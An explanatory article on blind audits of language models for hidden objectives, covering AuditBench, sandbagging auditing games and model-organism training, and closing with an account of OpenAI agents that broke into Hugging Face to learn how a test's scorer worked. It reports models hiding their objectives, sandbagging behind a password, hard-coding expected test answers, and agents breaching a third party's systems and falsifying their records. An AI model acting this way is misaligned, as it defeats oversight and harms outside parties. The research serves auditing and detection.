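Outsiders rarely know what data or starting weights went into a model, and even its developers may not know what objective the training produced. An auditor therefore often has only the finished model. Researchers test how much auditors can learn from it by holding blind audits, also called auditing games. One team trains a hidden trait into a model. A second team, which doesn't know what the trait is, investigates the model for a limited time and reports its conclusions. Because the first team knows the right answer, a judge can score the report.

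### A model that courted its graders

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to try to please reward models, an objective called reward-model sycophancy, and then trained it further to conceal this. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Organism Lottery* that teams identified the model's objective by inspecting which sparse autoencoder features were active. A feature for reward models shows only that the model has the concept, but an auditor can use it to decide what to ask about. Marks and colleagues also introduced the technique of having the model write the *user's* next message to get around the concealment. A model that has learned to hide something when it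 replies as an assistant may still reveal it in another role.

Four teams are too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it, and people who already know the answer can't repeat the audit. Bricken and colleagues solved the second problem in 2025 by replacing the human teams with AI agents, but they still had only one model with one objective.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

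Sheshadri and colleagues extended the agent approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 traits. Some traits resemble objectives, such as wanting users to become emotionally attached or secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Others are more like habits, such as growing peppier as a conversation goes on.

The researchers instilled each trait in two ways: training the model on 3,000 conversations that showed the trait, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and training it on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown the trait. Many of the models then confessed to the trait when asked, so the researchers used two methods to train them not to. The milder method trained them to imitate replies with the confession removed, and the stricter one also penalised the original confessions.

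The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the trait. The researchers ran 16 audits for each model and set-up.

| Additional tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with help | 58.0% |
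| Writing the user's next message, with help | 53.2% |
| Finishing a reply that the investigator began, with help | 51.6% |
| Records of conversations held by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

"With help" means that a second language model wrote many varied inputs and returned all the results. Without that help, the three techniques did no better than chat alone, at 34.5% to 35.0%.

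Tools that read or change a model's activations helped only with some models. With document-trained models that had the milder concealment training, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With strictly trained models, the same tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. One model's responses were sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 audits by chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features for AI governance led the investigator to ask about policy. But text completion with help, which doesn't require access to activations, succeeded in 15 of 16.

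Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which produced good evidence in separate tests often failed to help the investigator. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give several reasons for it. The investigator never used text completion in two thirds of the audits where it was available. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. The investigator also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder showed features for the format of programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

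The success rates therefore depend on the investigator as well as the tools, and a more capable investigator might narrow the gap. The scoring is also generous. Someone acting on an audit would need to know which of the ten guesses was right. Every model in the collection also had something to find, so the scoring did not penalize false alarms.

### Audits with harmless decoys

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is, without raising false alarms about harmless models. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

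To win, the auditing team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagger and at 50% or less for each harmless model. A referee also had to find their evidence reasonably clear. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, the auditors classified only one model correctly. They missed a sandbagger and accused all three harmless models. In a second phase, with another 80 person-hours and the ability to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, the same score they would have got by accusing every model.

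Training on a single correct worked example was enough to restore the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training for removing sandbagging but are more cautious about using it for detection. They can't estimate a general error rate from one auditing team and so few models.

False alarms matter even more when hidden objectives are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have one, and an auditor flags 9 of them but also wrongly flags 20% of the other 990. That makes 198 false alarms, so only 9 of the 207 flagged models, or about 4%, would have a hidden objective.

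### Whether planted traits resemble natural ones

A trait that researchers plant on purpose may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, because training on a narrow set of examples changes a model in a concentrated way. Minder and colleagues showed that amplifying the average difference in activations between the trained model and the original is often enough to expose the trait. A planted trait may also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team directly trained the models to sandbag, so the models could do it without reasoning about it in writing, where an auditor might have read it.

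Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method affects how easily audit tools find a trait. They planted three harmless traits in small models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods to make 61 models, and adjusted the training so that models with the same trait showed it about equally often. Any difference in how easily a tool found the trait should then come mostly from how the model acquired it.

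Most of the methods add further training to a finished model. In the most realistic one, the researchers worked the trait into the preference data originally used to train the open model OLMo, then repeated the preference training. They also made 96 "students" by training fresh models on the answers of "teacher" models that already had a trait. To avoid subliminal learning, they chose each student from a different model family than its teacher.

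One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table shows how often an investigator could name the trait from the oracle's answers.

| How the model acquired the trait | Trait identified |
|---|---|
| All models trained directly, on average | 41.1% |
| Trait worked into OLMo's original preference data | 10.8% |
| All students, on average | 16.3% |
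| Students of models with added preference training | 6.0% |

The researchers suggest that ordinary model organisms are easy to read partly because their training texts have an unnatural style, which a student doesn't pick up from its teacher's normal-sounding answers. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so random variation in training doesn't explain the gaps, but they checked this only for the cake beliefs.

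Apart from the low scores for these two methods, the ranking of the training methods changed with the trait, the model family and the tool. Mixing in unrelated text, which Minder and colleagues had found to hide a trait, lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made no real difference in four. The best results generally required a copy of the model from before it had the trait, which auditors of a commercial model may not have.

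Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, add that planting a trait can damage the rest of the model. They propose checking that a model organism shows the trait, keeps its general abilities, and writes and processes ordinary text much as the original does. In *Pando*, an earlier collection of models with hidden decision rules, some models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" about buying a car. When an auditor asked one to explain its decision, it gave no reason. Questioning would look useless on such a model, but only because of how its makers had trained it.

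Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the Pando models on pairs of better and worse answers, which largely repaired this kind of damage. They also recommend averaging each weight of the trained model, *w*₁, with the corresponding weight of the original, *w*₀:

*w* = (1 − *q*) · *w*₀ + *q* · *w*₁.

If training changed a weight from 1.0 to 1.5, setting *q* to 0.8 changes the weight to 1.4. In one model with an age bias, lowering *q* to 0.8 moved the model back towards the original in other respects but left the bias at full strength. The bias fell below the researchers' threshold only when *q* was 0.6 or less.

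Wang and colleagues examined 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery* using the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations directly into words. The lens exposed the traits more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76), though one might expect traits to be harder to find in those models.

They then audited 163 medical models with planted biases about a patient's sex, age or race. The Jacobian lens revealed more of the race bias in models with better medical accuracy (correlation 0.49), but less of the sex bias in models with better chat quality (−0.40). How often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning better predicted whether an auditor would find it by questioning alone (0.79).

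These results make it hard to say whether success rates on planted traits are too high or too low. The model organisms that came closest to ordinary training were among the hardest to read, which suggests that success rates on typical ones are too high. But less damage sometimes made a trait easier to read. The researchers chose every trait in advance, so none of the experiments tested one that had arisen by accident.

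### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data sets, while taking ExploitGym, a test that requires them to exploit a particular flaw in a program. The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that, by OpenAI's early account, the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. Nobody had planted a motive, so there was no known answer to check that account against.

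In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded instead that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the test, rather than by stealing answers. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

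The agents' situation supports this. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way, and many agents were already confident that theirs was one of them. A legitimate solution would not have helped them, but knowing how the scorer worked might have let them trick it into giving a pass. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes in a summary with the same title that the most common reason in the agents' own reasoning was to learn about the scorer so they could trick or tamper with it. Other agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or shared infrastructure and credentials.

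METR gives no probability for its conclusion and calls its answers preliminary. It is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones, mainly because there was too much material for people to read. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse most of it, which made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and METR can't rule out that its analysis was deliberately misleading. Some attackers had also falsified parts of their records, although the only cases METR found were small, obvious tests.

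Even if METR is right about the immediate motive, the agents' broader objective remains unclear. They may have wanted a passing score for themselves or success for the group. Some agents ended their own runs to gather information for others, which suggests they wanted the group to succeed, but several of these already believed they would fail and so had little to lose. Another agent abandoned an experiment that could have helped the others because it threatened its own task. METR was not asked to investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

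### Predicting and changing what a model does

Correctly describing a planted trait is weak evidence that an auditor has read a model's objective. A stronger test is whether the auditor can predict what the model will do in new situations, especially ones where other plausible objectives would lead to different behaviour. *Pando* does this on a small scale by scoring the auditor's inferred rule on decisions the auditor hasn't seen. Each such test can exclude some rival objectives, but the theorems on ambiguity mean that no set of them can exclude all.

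The auditor should also be able to change the behaviour by steering. If an auditor thinks that a certain direction in the activations drives a model to please reward models, suppressing that direction should stop the model from trying to please them, even in situations the auditor hadn't used to find the direction. The model should still be able to explain what a reward model is. If its explanations got worse and it kept trying to please reward models, the auditor would have found only the model's concept of a reward model. Persona vectors can be used to run this test for traits that someone has already named. Steering has to be selective to count as evidence, since the honesty steering in *AuditBench* changed what models said without revealing what they pursued.

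When there is no known answer, changing the situation can help test a proposed motive. *Why Did My Model Do That*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that careful changes to a model's prompt or surroundings were by far the most effective way to check such hypotheses. In one case, the researchers traced deception by DeepSeek R1 to a tendency to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that they had made up for it. The post warns that it can be hard to know what else a change affects, and recommends looking for agreement between several methods.

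A similar test could distinguish between the explanations of the Hugging Face attack. If the agents' main goal was to understand the scorer, telling new copies exactly how it works should remove most of their reason to break in. If the goal was to get solutions to their tasks, this information should matter much less. METR could not try this on the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and blocked even its own researchers from using it.
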